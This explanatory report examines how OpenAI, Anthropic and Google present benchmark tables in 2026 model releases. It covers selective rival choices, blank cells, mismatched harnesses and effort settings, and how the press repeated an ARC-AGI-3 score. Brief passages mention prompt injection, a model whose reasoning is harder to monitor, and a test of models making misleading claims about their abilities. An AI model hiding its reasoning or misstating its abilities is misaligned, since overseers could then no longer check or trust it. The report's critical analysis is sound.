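# Selective comparisons and missing disclosures in frontier AI model releases

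## What does an AI company publish when it releases a model?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of data, that writes text and computer code and increasingly operates a computer by itself. A small number of companies build the most capable ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google (through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind). Most of them release a new leading model every few months, along with documents on what the model can do, how it compares with its rivals and what risks it carries. Each company writes its own documents and decides what to include. Customers use them to choose a model, journalists to report which company is ahead, and safety researchers and governments to look for signs of danger.

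### The documents

Most people see only the release announcement, a post on the company's website for customers and the press. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, is typical. OpenAI introduces the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned" ("aligned" means, roughly, that it does what people intend). The post then covers computer use, office work, coding, science and cybersecurity, with quotations from early users, and ends with prices and a long table of scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has much the same structure. These posts are advertising, but they can include bad news. OpenAI discloses in the Astra post that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

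The comparison table is the part that journalists and customers are most likely to repeat. Its rows are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Its columns are the new model and the models readers can compare it with, called baselines. OpenAI's table for Astra has 40 rows and six columns, with a dash wherever OpenAI gives no score. Anthropic published its table for Claude Fable 5 as an image in its June 2026 announcement.

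Footnotes under or beside the table explain how the company got its numbers. OpenAI has 17 of them. A few just cite literature, but others change what a number means. Google DeepMind puts this information on a separate methodology page. Its *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash states who ran the test for most benchmarks, and for some also how often and with what software.

A model card is a more formal document on a model's intended use, test results, limits and risks. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, describes them as "simple, structured overviews" of a model's design and evaluation. The company's eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers the model's inputs and outputs, training data, hardware, distribution, test results, limitations and content safety. It also covers "frontier safety", which means tests for severe dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.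 The audiences for a model card include safety researchers and developers who build on the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards instead, which also cover the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 has a paragraph on alignment and leaves the full assessment to the system card. Anthropic reports there, for example, how well the model resists prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

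A document's title doesn't reliably indicate what it contains. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) groups its safety tests under abuse potential, "concerning propensities" and dual-use capabilities, and another company would put much of this material in a system card. Google has recently moved much of the same material into a separate report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A card is also not always complete on its own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the previous model's card for known limitations, acceptable use, evaluation approach and safety policies.

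The technical report is the longest of these documents and the closest to a scientific paper. In it, a developer explains to other researchers how it built and tested a model or family of models. The report may lag behind the product. For example, the Gemini 3 Pro card links to the technical report on Gemini 2.5, the previous generation.

A reader might turn to the cards and reports for basic facts about the model. The parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size, is the number of adjustable values in it. This count needs a qualifier for a "mixture-of-experts" model such as Gemini 3 Pro, which uses only part of its parameters for each piece of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, whatever else the developer withholds. It is open-source only if the developer also releases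 the code and the information about the data that others need to study, change and share it. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 94 open-weight models, only 10 fully open-source models and 35 closed models among the 2025 releases of eleven leading developers.

According to Baack and colleagues, press releases and company blogs have largely replaced reviewed papers as the main place for claims about the best model, and now define the state of the art for researchers as well as the public. Speed is probably one reason. The main AI conferences usually publish papers five to six months after the submission deadline. Google DeepMind's index dates the model cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between 19 May and 2 September 2026, so a conference paper on the oldest of these models would have come out after the newest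 was already in use. But company posts don't go through referees, who could demand a missing baseline or ask how a rival model was tested.

### How one number in the table comes about

In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Whoever runs such a test chooses the exact versions of the model and benchmark, the reasoning effort (how much computation the model spends before it answers), the number of attempts and the scoring rule. They also choose the harness, which is the software around the model during the test and sets its instructions, tools, memory, retries and limits. The company publishing the score may have run the test itself or copied the number from whoever did.

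An invented example shows how much these choices can affect a comparison. A company compares its model A with a rival's model B on 200 programming tasks. In the first run, A solves 124 and B solves 120, so A leads by 62% to 60%. Each later row of the table changes only one thing from the first run.

| What changes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the spring versions of both models, benchmark version 1, one shared harness, maximum effort, one attempt, no partial credit, A's developer runs the test | **62%** | 60% |
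| Model version: B's summer update replaces the spring version | 62% | **64%** |
| Benchmark version: version 2 drops 20 faulty tasks | 60% | **63%** |
| Harness: the software lets a model try again after a failed command | 63% | **66%** |
| Reasoning effort: medium for both models | 50% | **54%** |
| Attempts: four per task, and one success is enough | 62% | **88%** |
| Scoring rule: half credit for half-finished work | 64% | **70%** |
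| Tester: an outside organisation runs both models | 59% | **60%** |

Some of these reversals follow from simple arithmetic. If A had passed 16 of the 20 faulty tasks and B only 6, removing those tasks would leave A with 108 of 180 and B with 114. Partial credit on the full set could also put B ahead. If A half-finished 8 of the tasks it failed and B half-finished 40, half credit for each would raise A's score from 124 to 128 and B's from 120 to 140.

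The row on attempts has the widest gap. Suppose A solves the same 124 of the 200 tasks every time, so four attempts don't raise its score. B reliably solves 80 tasks and has a one-in-three chance on each of the remaining 120. In a single attempt, it solves 80 + 40 = 120 on average. With four attempts, its chance of solving an uncertain task at least once is 1 − (2/3)⁴, about 80%, and the expected total rises to about 176. B's 60% is the right figure for a user who asks once, and its 88% is right for a user who can ask four times and recognise the right answer.

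Every row has a counterpart in real releases. A model's name may not be enough to identify which model a score belongs to. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card gives two versions new names because the older one had also been called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5, with strict safeguards, and as Mythos 5, with some of them lifted for approved users. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' documents, Mythos 5 scores 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable 5 scores lower, at 84.3%, because the weaker model sometimes took over in the middle of a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 83.4%, so Anthropic's lead is 4.6 points with Mythos 5 but only 0.9 points with Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an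 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes professional testers who could not readily tell which model was answering them. Careful labels help, as on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's page for a later model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, where the title and the heading "Max, Default Fallback" show the version, the effort setting and what happens when the safeguards are triggered.

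A benchmark's version number matters most when its tasks change but its name doesn't. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 61.2 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 58.7 on version 4.1.1 of an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), dated 30 September, lists them at 53 and 41. Both scores dropped, so the most likely cause is a revision of the index in between. The gap between the models is 2.5 points in OpenAI's table and 12 in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

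The harness can lower a model's score as well as raise it. On a new test of breaking into the Chrome browser, OpenAI reports 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, the company calls the 5.5% an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. With fewer limits, the older model reached 11.5%. Astra still scores much higher, but part of the apparent gap came from the limit.

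There is no common unit for reasoning effort. For each benchmark, OpenAI reports the best score "at any effort", so two figures in the same column may come from different settings. Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 4 Argon at "high", the top setting it offered, and Astra at "max". The two models tied at 53, but Argon produced an average of 62,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task and Astra 27,000.

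On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI printed the lower figure in its table. Google DeepMind also counts single attempts for Gemini 3.5 Flash unless it notes otherwise, and rules out majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most common answer. Scoring rules often appear only as a few words next to the benchmark's name, such as "partial score" or "length-adjusted" in OpenAI's table.

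The last row of the invented table differs from the others because the tester's identity doesn't affect a score by itself. It stands for unrecorded details of the run, such as how long the engineers spent adjusting the instructions for the model they know best. This is why it matters whether a number is a self-reported score, which a developer measured on its own model, or the result of a third-party evaluation by an organisation that did not develop the model. For a rival's model, the company can either rerun the test under the same conditions as its own or print a copied score from another publication. In the Gemini 3.5 Flash document, Google DeepMind copies the scores rivals reported for themselves by default, with listed exceptions that include a long-document test it ran on every model. OpenAI copied some scores and reran others, including those for all the Claude models on HealthBench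 Professional, a medical benchmark.

### False numbers, unfair comparisons and missing facts

Critics of release announcements often speak of misleading benchmarks in general, which runs together faults of very different gravity.

The most serious fault is a false number, a score that the developer did not obtain under the conditions it states. Proving that a number is false requires the original test records or a retest under the same conditions. This also seems to be the least common fault. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 essay by Chan, calls outright fraud rare and specific claims about benchmark performance "almost always correct". Chan is a researcher who works on model evaluations, but does not support this judgement with a count.

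Chan considers unfair comparisons far more common, in which each score is accurate but the test conditions differ. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, against 86.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, while the other models' scores came from tests without that prompting. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. The caption mentioned the technique for GPT-4o but did not make clear that it wasn't used for the other models. Readers can catch such differences by checking the test conditions for each model, if the company has published them. Unfair comparisons can also be unintentional, because companies update their models without much notice, and Chan points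 out that even researchers at other laboratories struggle to pick the right version to compare with.

In OpenAI's table for Astra, the scores listed under "Claude Fable" for two benchmarks belong to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. The scores are real and a footnote gives their origin, but someone who reads only the table would wrongly attribute them to Fable.

Omissions are the hardest fault to judge, because the document doesn't show what the company knew and left out. Chan noticed that OpenAI's post on GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. The suspicion is reasonable, but somebody would have to run the tests to confirm it. Some gaps have an innocent explanation. OpenAI says it left two Claude models out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because they refuse most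 of the questions. Other omissions concern the model rather than its scores. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro card names the type of architecture, the kind of chip and the broad categories of training data, but gives neither the parameter count nor the amount of training compute. Google certainly knows both numbers, and outsiders could not get them by retesting the model.

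## Which rival models appear in the comparison tables, and which are missing?

A company that releases a model chooses which other models to compare it with. It can include only its own previous model, or add rivals' best models or their older and cheaper ones. It can also leave out a strong rival, or give a rival's score on some rows and a dash on others. Dartmouth's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison*, a guide for users of the college's chat service, warns that providers choose what to release and which benchmarks to run, "which makes a true comparison difficult". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made most of these choices in their releases of autumn 2026.

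### Only the company's own predecessor

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026), a critical essay on the launch page, describes a comparison table that includes no rival models. Each of its nine rows gives one score for Opus 5.5 and one for Opus 5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The score rises from 52.3% to 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 26.9% to 40.0% on AutomationBench, a test of automating office work.

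Opus 5 customers can conclude from the table that the new model is probably better at these tasks, but the table doesn't help anyone choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. An advantage of comparing a model with its predecessor is that one company runs both and can keep the conditions equal. Maier complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. The launch page lists maximum effort as the test setting but omits the effort level used for the Opus 5 scores. The largest gain is on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of scientific tasks, where the score doubles from 29.0% to 58.7%. Maier thinks either the model improved enormously or Anthropic measured the older model under conditions that didn't suit it.

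Scores published by other companies support the first explanation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra table lists Opus 5 at 30.0% on the same benchmark, and Google DeepMind later listed Opus 5.5 at 59.0%, in a row credited to Artificial Analysis. Both figures are within about a point of Anthropic's, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have handicapped its older model on this test, though it should have stated the setting.

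Filling in a missing rival's score from another source is hard, because different testers can get different results for the same model. Artificial Analysis tested both Opus 5.5 and Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and its results, which appear in Google's table, put Opus 5.5 half a point ahead, at 59.6% to 59.1%. A reader who instead compared the 66.4% for Opus 5.5 with the 57.9% for Astra in OpenAI's table would find a lead of 8.5 points.

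Anthropic also compares new models with others in its own range. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it places Opus 5 close to its more expensive Fable 5 and admits that Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. These comparisons are useful to customers who have already chosen Anthropic.

### A rival's older or cheaper model

The only Google model in OpenAI's Astra table is Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper class of models, but OpenAI had little choice. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), published on 3 September, describes Google's flagship as "still nowhere to be seen". Google's last model above the Flash class, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was more than half a year old. It scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so OpenAI had chosen the stronger of the two. A reader can conclude that Astra did better than Google's current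 product on the rows with a Gemini score, but can infer little about how it compares with the model Google was about to announce.

Google's November 2026 table for Gemini 4 Neon is harder to excuse. It compares Neon with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Neon beats every rival score shown in 16 of 19 rows. The table omits Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which both outscored Neon in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). On 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, law and finance, Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 16.4% and Neon 10.1%. Release dates don't explain why Google included Sol but not Astra, since both came out in mid-November.

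Price might explain the choice of rivals. Kan and colleagues call Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Google may have picked models in Neon's price range. Google also seems to have matched by class when it compared another of its models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra. Matching by class is a sound way to compare models if the company says it is doing so. But Google put the Neon table under the heading "Frontier performance in complex workflows", so a reader could easily think Neon had beaten the best models available. The table shows only that Neon does better than two particular models on most of the chosen tests.

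### The GPT-6 Astra table

OpenAI's table for Astra has four columns for rivals: Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table has 40 rows, so there are 160 cells for rival scores, and OpenAI filled 71 of them (44%). It filled 38 of the 40 cells for its own previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Category | Rows | Rival cells filled | Rows with no rival score | Rows where Astra trails |
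|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6 | 21 of 24 | 0 | 3 |
| Academic | 4 | 13 of 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | 7 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Professional | 7 | 14 of 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Computer use | 3 | 4 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 5 of 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Science and health | 4 | 4 of 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Alignment | 6 | 3 of 24 | 5 | 0 |
| Long context | 2 | 0 of 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **71 of 160** | **13** | **5** |

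The number of missing scores also varies by rival. Fable 5 and Opus 5 have 23 scores each, Fable 5.1 has 17 and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 8. Fable 5.1 ranks highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis index, yet OpenAI gives no computer-use scores for it.

When a row has dashes, the best score shown is only the best among the models with scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Astra scores 96.0% and its closest rival, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores 95.3%. If OpenAI had left out Gemini's score, as it did on 32 other rows, Astra's lead would have looked like 2.3 points instead of 0.7.

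Astra leads on 21 of the 27 rows that include a rival's score. It ties with Fable 5 on one, the oldest of the three abstract reasoning tests, and trails on five. It trails by the most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where it scores 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. On the Artificial Analysis index, Astra's 61.2 is below all three Claude models, the highest of which scores 65.7. It is also 1.1 points behind Opus 5 on the same firm's coding index. The other two rows where it trails are versions of the coding benchmark FrontierCode, by 0.4 and 0.2 points. OpenAI was therefore willing to publish results where Astra trails, including two on well-known tests where the gap is clear.

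In its footnotes, OpenAI attributes six of the twelve dashes in the rows for the three biology and chemistry benchmarks to refusals by Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It gives no reason for the other six, which are for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

OpenAI says that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it used only Claude scores from the official settings. This probably explains the dash for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading when it tested that model. That would be a good reason to omit the score if OpenAI applied it throughout, but it printed Claude scores on BenchCAD, a benchmark in the professional category, that reflect three modifications. Anthropic describes both sets of changes in the same document.

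Only one of the six rows in the alignment category includes rival scores. On that row, an internal test of safe computer use, Astra has a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the best Claude model. Two of the other five rows involve Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's own coding product that checks what an agent is about to do, so it's reasonable to leave out competitors' models there. OpenAI doesn't explain the blanks on the remaining three rows, one of which measures how often a model makes misleading claims about its abilities. OpenAI says in its announcement that Astra causes fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model it tested. In the table, that comparison is based on one benchmark and three Claude models, with no Google model. Astra did much better than those three on that test. Four of the other five rows compare it only with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the fifth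 has no score for Sol either.

### Rivals left out of the Gemini 4 Argon table

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it widely two weeks later. It compared the model with strong rivals. 凤凰网's *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, names GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026), a French article on the table Google published in October, reports that Argon won 14 of 19 tests, while Opus 5.5 had the best average in coding. Google, like OpenAI, published some results in which its own model lost.

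Google's named rivals do not include Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, both of which would have made Argon look less impressive. In the Artificial Analysis ranking that 凤凰网 reproduced, Sonnet 5.5 ranked above Argon, and GPT-6.1 Sol was one point behind it, at 52 against 53. Artificial Analysis put Argon's cost at $1.99 per task during a half-price launch offer, which was 2.7 times the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol. At the full price of $3.98, the ratio would be about 5.4. From Google's choice of rivals, a reader could conclude that Argon competes with the most prominent models from OpenAI and Anthropic without learning that a much cheaper model scored almost the same on a broad index.

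Google had a fair excuse for leaving out Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in September. Schenck (2026) noted in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that both models had come out in the few days before the announcement. A company can't rerun a long list of tests in that time, although Artificial Analysis had scores for both almost at once. The excuse is weaker for Google's next table, for Gemini 4 Carbon, where Google DeepMind used the same three rivals and again left out both models. It may have wanted to compare flagships only with other flagships.

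The Carbon table has far fewer gaps than OpenAI's, with scores in 46 of the 51 cells for rival models. It also includes Argon, by then one of Google's older models. Argon leads the three rivals on only five of the 16 rows where it has a score, ties on one and trails on ten. Carbon leads them on 14 of 17. Argon and Astra both scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in September, but in the version Google used for the Carbon table, Argon scores 50 and Astra 57. Every number in the October and Carbon tables could be correct, because Google changed many of the tests in between. But someone who saw only the October table would have had a much better impression of how Argon compared with the same rivals.

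Chinese models are missing from OpenAI's Astra table and from Google's tables for Neon and Carbon. Including them probably wouldn't change which model comes first. Kan and colleagues compared models including recent releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot, and the best model from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic was Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth place. The omission matters more to buyers with small budgets. Kan and colleagues also identified the best-performing models at each level of cost. Almost all came from OpenAI, but the Chinese model DeepSeek v4.1 Flash narrowly made the list at the cheapest end.

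### Telling a good reason from selection

Refusals are probably the best reason for a missing score. AI companies train their models to decline some dangerous requests and add filters that block others, so a test of biology or hacking may measure the safeguards more than the ability. Kan and colleagues found that filters lowered the overall scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They published one ranking with all fields and another without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters sometimes activate. Two rankings are more useful than a missing score, because some readers want to know what a model is able to do and others want to know what it will do for them. OpenAI handled refusals differently on HealthBench Professional, letting Opus 5 answer whenever Fable 5.1 refused. A company that omits a rival's score could at least publish the share of questions the rival refused, so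 that others could check it.

When a company relies on rivals' self-reported scores, as Google does in its *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, a blank may mean only that the rival never published a result. Readers can check by looking for the benchmark in the rival's announcement and system card. If the score is there, the company chose to leave it out, perhaps because the test conditions differed.

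A rival model may also be technically unable to take a test. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) says that the longest version of one test, at about a million tokens, was more text than non-Gemini models could take in at once. A similar limit could explain why OpenAI's two long-context rows, which also run up to a million tokens, have no rival scores. But it can't explain the missing Gemini scores if Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts as much text as its predecessor. It probably doesn't explain the missing Fable 5.1 scores either, because Google later published a score for that model on another test with texts of 256,000 to a million tokens.

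Lack of access is a good reason not to test a rival's model for as long as it lasts. Argon was open only to selected users on 30 September, so a competitor releasing a model that week would have had to rely on published scores. A rival's terms of service could also restrict testing by competitors. OpenAI doesn't cite such a restriction in its footnotes, and it tested all the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional.

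Cost is a weaker excuse for a company of this size. Artificial Analysis paid an average of $3.26 per task to run Astra on its index. At that rate, a 200-task benchmark would cost about $650 per model. Long tasks can cost much more, and engineers have little time to spare before a launch, but the price of a single run doesn't explain many of the blank cells.

The neighbouring rows cover three of OpenAI's internal benchmarks, for design, data science and database migration. OpenAI tested Fable 5 on all three, Fable 5.1 only on database migration and Opus 5 on none. It evidently had access to the Claude models and a working setup for at least one of them, so lack of access and terms of service probably don't explain the gaps. OpenAI may have run out of time, or it may have stopped when it had a comparison it liked, but the table doesn't show which.

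The pattern of wins and losses is also what we would expect if OpenAI had left out unflattering scores, though it could be luck. On 17 rows of the Astra table, OpenAI gives scores for at least three rivals, 58 scores in all, and 11 of these are better than Astra's. On ten other rows it gives scores for only one or two rivals, 13 in all, and Astra beats every one. If rivals won as often on these ten rows as on the other 17, we would expect them to win two or three of the 13 comparisons. The chance of their winning none would be (47/58)¹³, or about 6.5%, if the comparisons were independent. They are not, because the Claude models tend to be strong on the same tests, so the real chance is probably higher.

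Scores from outside OpenAI for the blank cells would be much better evidence. If Astra lost in those cells far more often than in the ones OpenAI filled, selective reporting would be the likely explanation. At least one blank doesn't keep Astra in first place. OpenAI gives no score for Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis coding index, where Astra already trails both Fable 5 and Opus 5.

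## Were the models in a table tested in the same way?

Two scores printed side by side can come from different tests. A company usually measures its own new model shortly before the launch, with its latest software and plenty of computation. The scores it prints for rivals may be months old and may come from a leaderboard or a rival's announcement, where someone else chose the harness, the effort setting and sometimes the version of the benchmark. The ARC-AGI-3 row in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra is an unusually well documented case, because an outside organisation ran the tests and published most of the details.

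### The ARC-AGI-3 row

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

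OpenAI lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI says it used its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". It doesn't say there which harness produced the other two scores.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only what it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, these features carry its private reasoning over from one request to the next. They also replace older material with a summary when the record gets too long, a process developers call compaction.

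| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | **62.7%** | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
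| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, and the adapter is cheaper at every effort level.

OpenAI's row combines results from different months. ARC Prize published Opus 5's score of 30.2% in July. It ran the model only at high effort because the testing window was short, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). It had also tested Sol, which scored 7.8% with the standard harness. In September, ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels with both harnesses, and OpenAI printed the highest of those twelve scores beside the two older ones.

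Choosing the best effort level gives a model several attempts where its rival had one. OpenAI does this throughout the table. If six runs have the same true score and independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. On ARC-AGI-3 the choice made little difference. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. OpenAI therefore probably switched to the high-effort result before the launch and gained 1.3 points. But in many rows of these tables the top two models are only about a point apart, so the same choice could decide which one leads.

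The harness matters far more. The next table shows what the row would look like under more equal conditions.

| Conditions | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As OpenAI printed it | 99.9% | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| Standard harness, best published score | 62.7% | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| Standard harness, high effort | 54.8% | – | 30.2% |
| OpenAI's two memory settings switched on | 99.9% | 38.3% (public games only) | – |

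Astra leads by a wide margin in every row, but its lead over Opus 5 falls from 69.7 points to 32.5 with the standard harness, and to 24.6 if both models run at high effort. The last comparison is still approximate, because "high" may not mean the same amount of computation at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI's argument against its own baseline

Five weeks before it launched Astra, OpenAI had publicly argued that the 7.8% was unfair to Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI staff members say they were puzzled that a model that had solved a longstanding mathematics problem and finished a Pokémon game could do so badly at simple puzzles. They looked at the records of play and blamed the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again on every move from a list of past moves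 and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI then ran the games through its own interface, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol now solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, so it considers the higher score closer to the performance customers get.

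ARC Prize partly agreed. Its first response, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, was that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, then said that he rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. There was also a dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, the supposedly neutral harness had favoured Anthropic.

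In September, ARC Prize decided to report results from both harnesses. Its testing policy now requires a label on each result and describes the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it.

OpenAI has a good case for the two settings. A person playing these games doesn't forget the plan after every move, and few customers would use a model that did. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the bare test. It wants to know how close models are to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It thinks a system with that ability should manage with its own notes.

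Using one harness for Astra and the other for the models beside it is hard to defend. OpenAI had explained at length why 7.8% understated what Sol could do, then used that number to show how far Astra had come. It could have added Sol's 38.3% in a footnote, with a warning that the score came from the public games. It did almost the same for the new Chrome hacking test, where a footnote gives the higher score Sol got with fewer limits.

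Nobody has published a score for Opus 5 with the Provider Adapter. Strands Agents, which makes another harness, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 completed every level with it. Strands Agents was advertising a product and presumably used the public games, which developers can practise on, so this isn't equivalent to ARC Prize's result for Astra. Still, the same model scored 30.2% in one setup and almost 100% in another, so the 30.2% is poor evidence of how Opus 5 would compare with Astra if both had good memory.

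### How the press carried the number

Journalists mostly repeated the table row as OpenAI had printed it. The day after the launch, the technology site TNW (2026) contrasted Astra, at 99.9%, with a predecessor that "scored just 7.8%". A second TNW article, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, reported that Astra had reached human parity on an independently run benchmark. The benchmark was independent, but ARC Prize had used the Provider Adapter to compare Astra with humans. With that harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

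A Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), gives an even larger contrast, from 0.51% half a year earlier to 99.9%, against a human average of 48%. The 48% matches an estimate in OpenAI's July post, which lists it alongside scores on the public games. ARC Prize measured the 99.9% on a different set of games. It calls these games semi-private because it keeps them off the internet but has to send them to the companies' systems during a test.

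The Decoder had made a similar mistake in July, when it reported that Sol's score of 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol had played the public games, while Opus 5 had played the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's policy is to treat a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets as normal, so Sol's lead of 8.1 points could come from the choice of games alone.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the site's launch coverage, which had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat. It gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison, which is still a very large improvement for one generation of a model. ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores on launch day, so journalists could have found the like-for-like comparison on the benchmark's website.

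### Four tables in one week

Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1), Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash), Meta (Muse Spark 1.3) and OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) released models within about a week of each other around the start of September 2026. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the four companies' tables. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the companies published 75.4% for Muse Spark, 74.1% for Astra, 73.7% for Gemini and 67.4% for Fable 5.1. By these figures, Meta had the best programming model and Anthropic was well behind. But when Artificial Analysis ran its own test of programming agents, Fable 5.1 came first with 70 points and Astra had 67, according to TNW. Although the tests differ, this result makes the DeepSWE order look doubtful.

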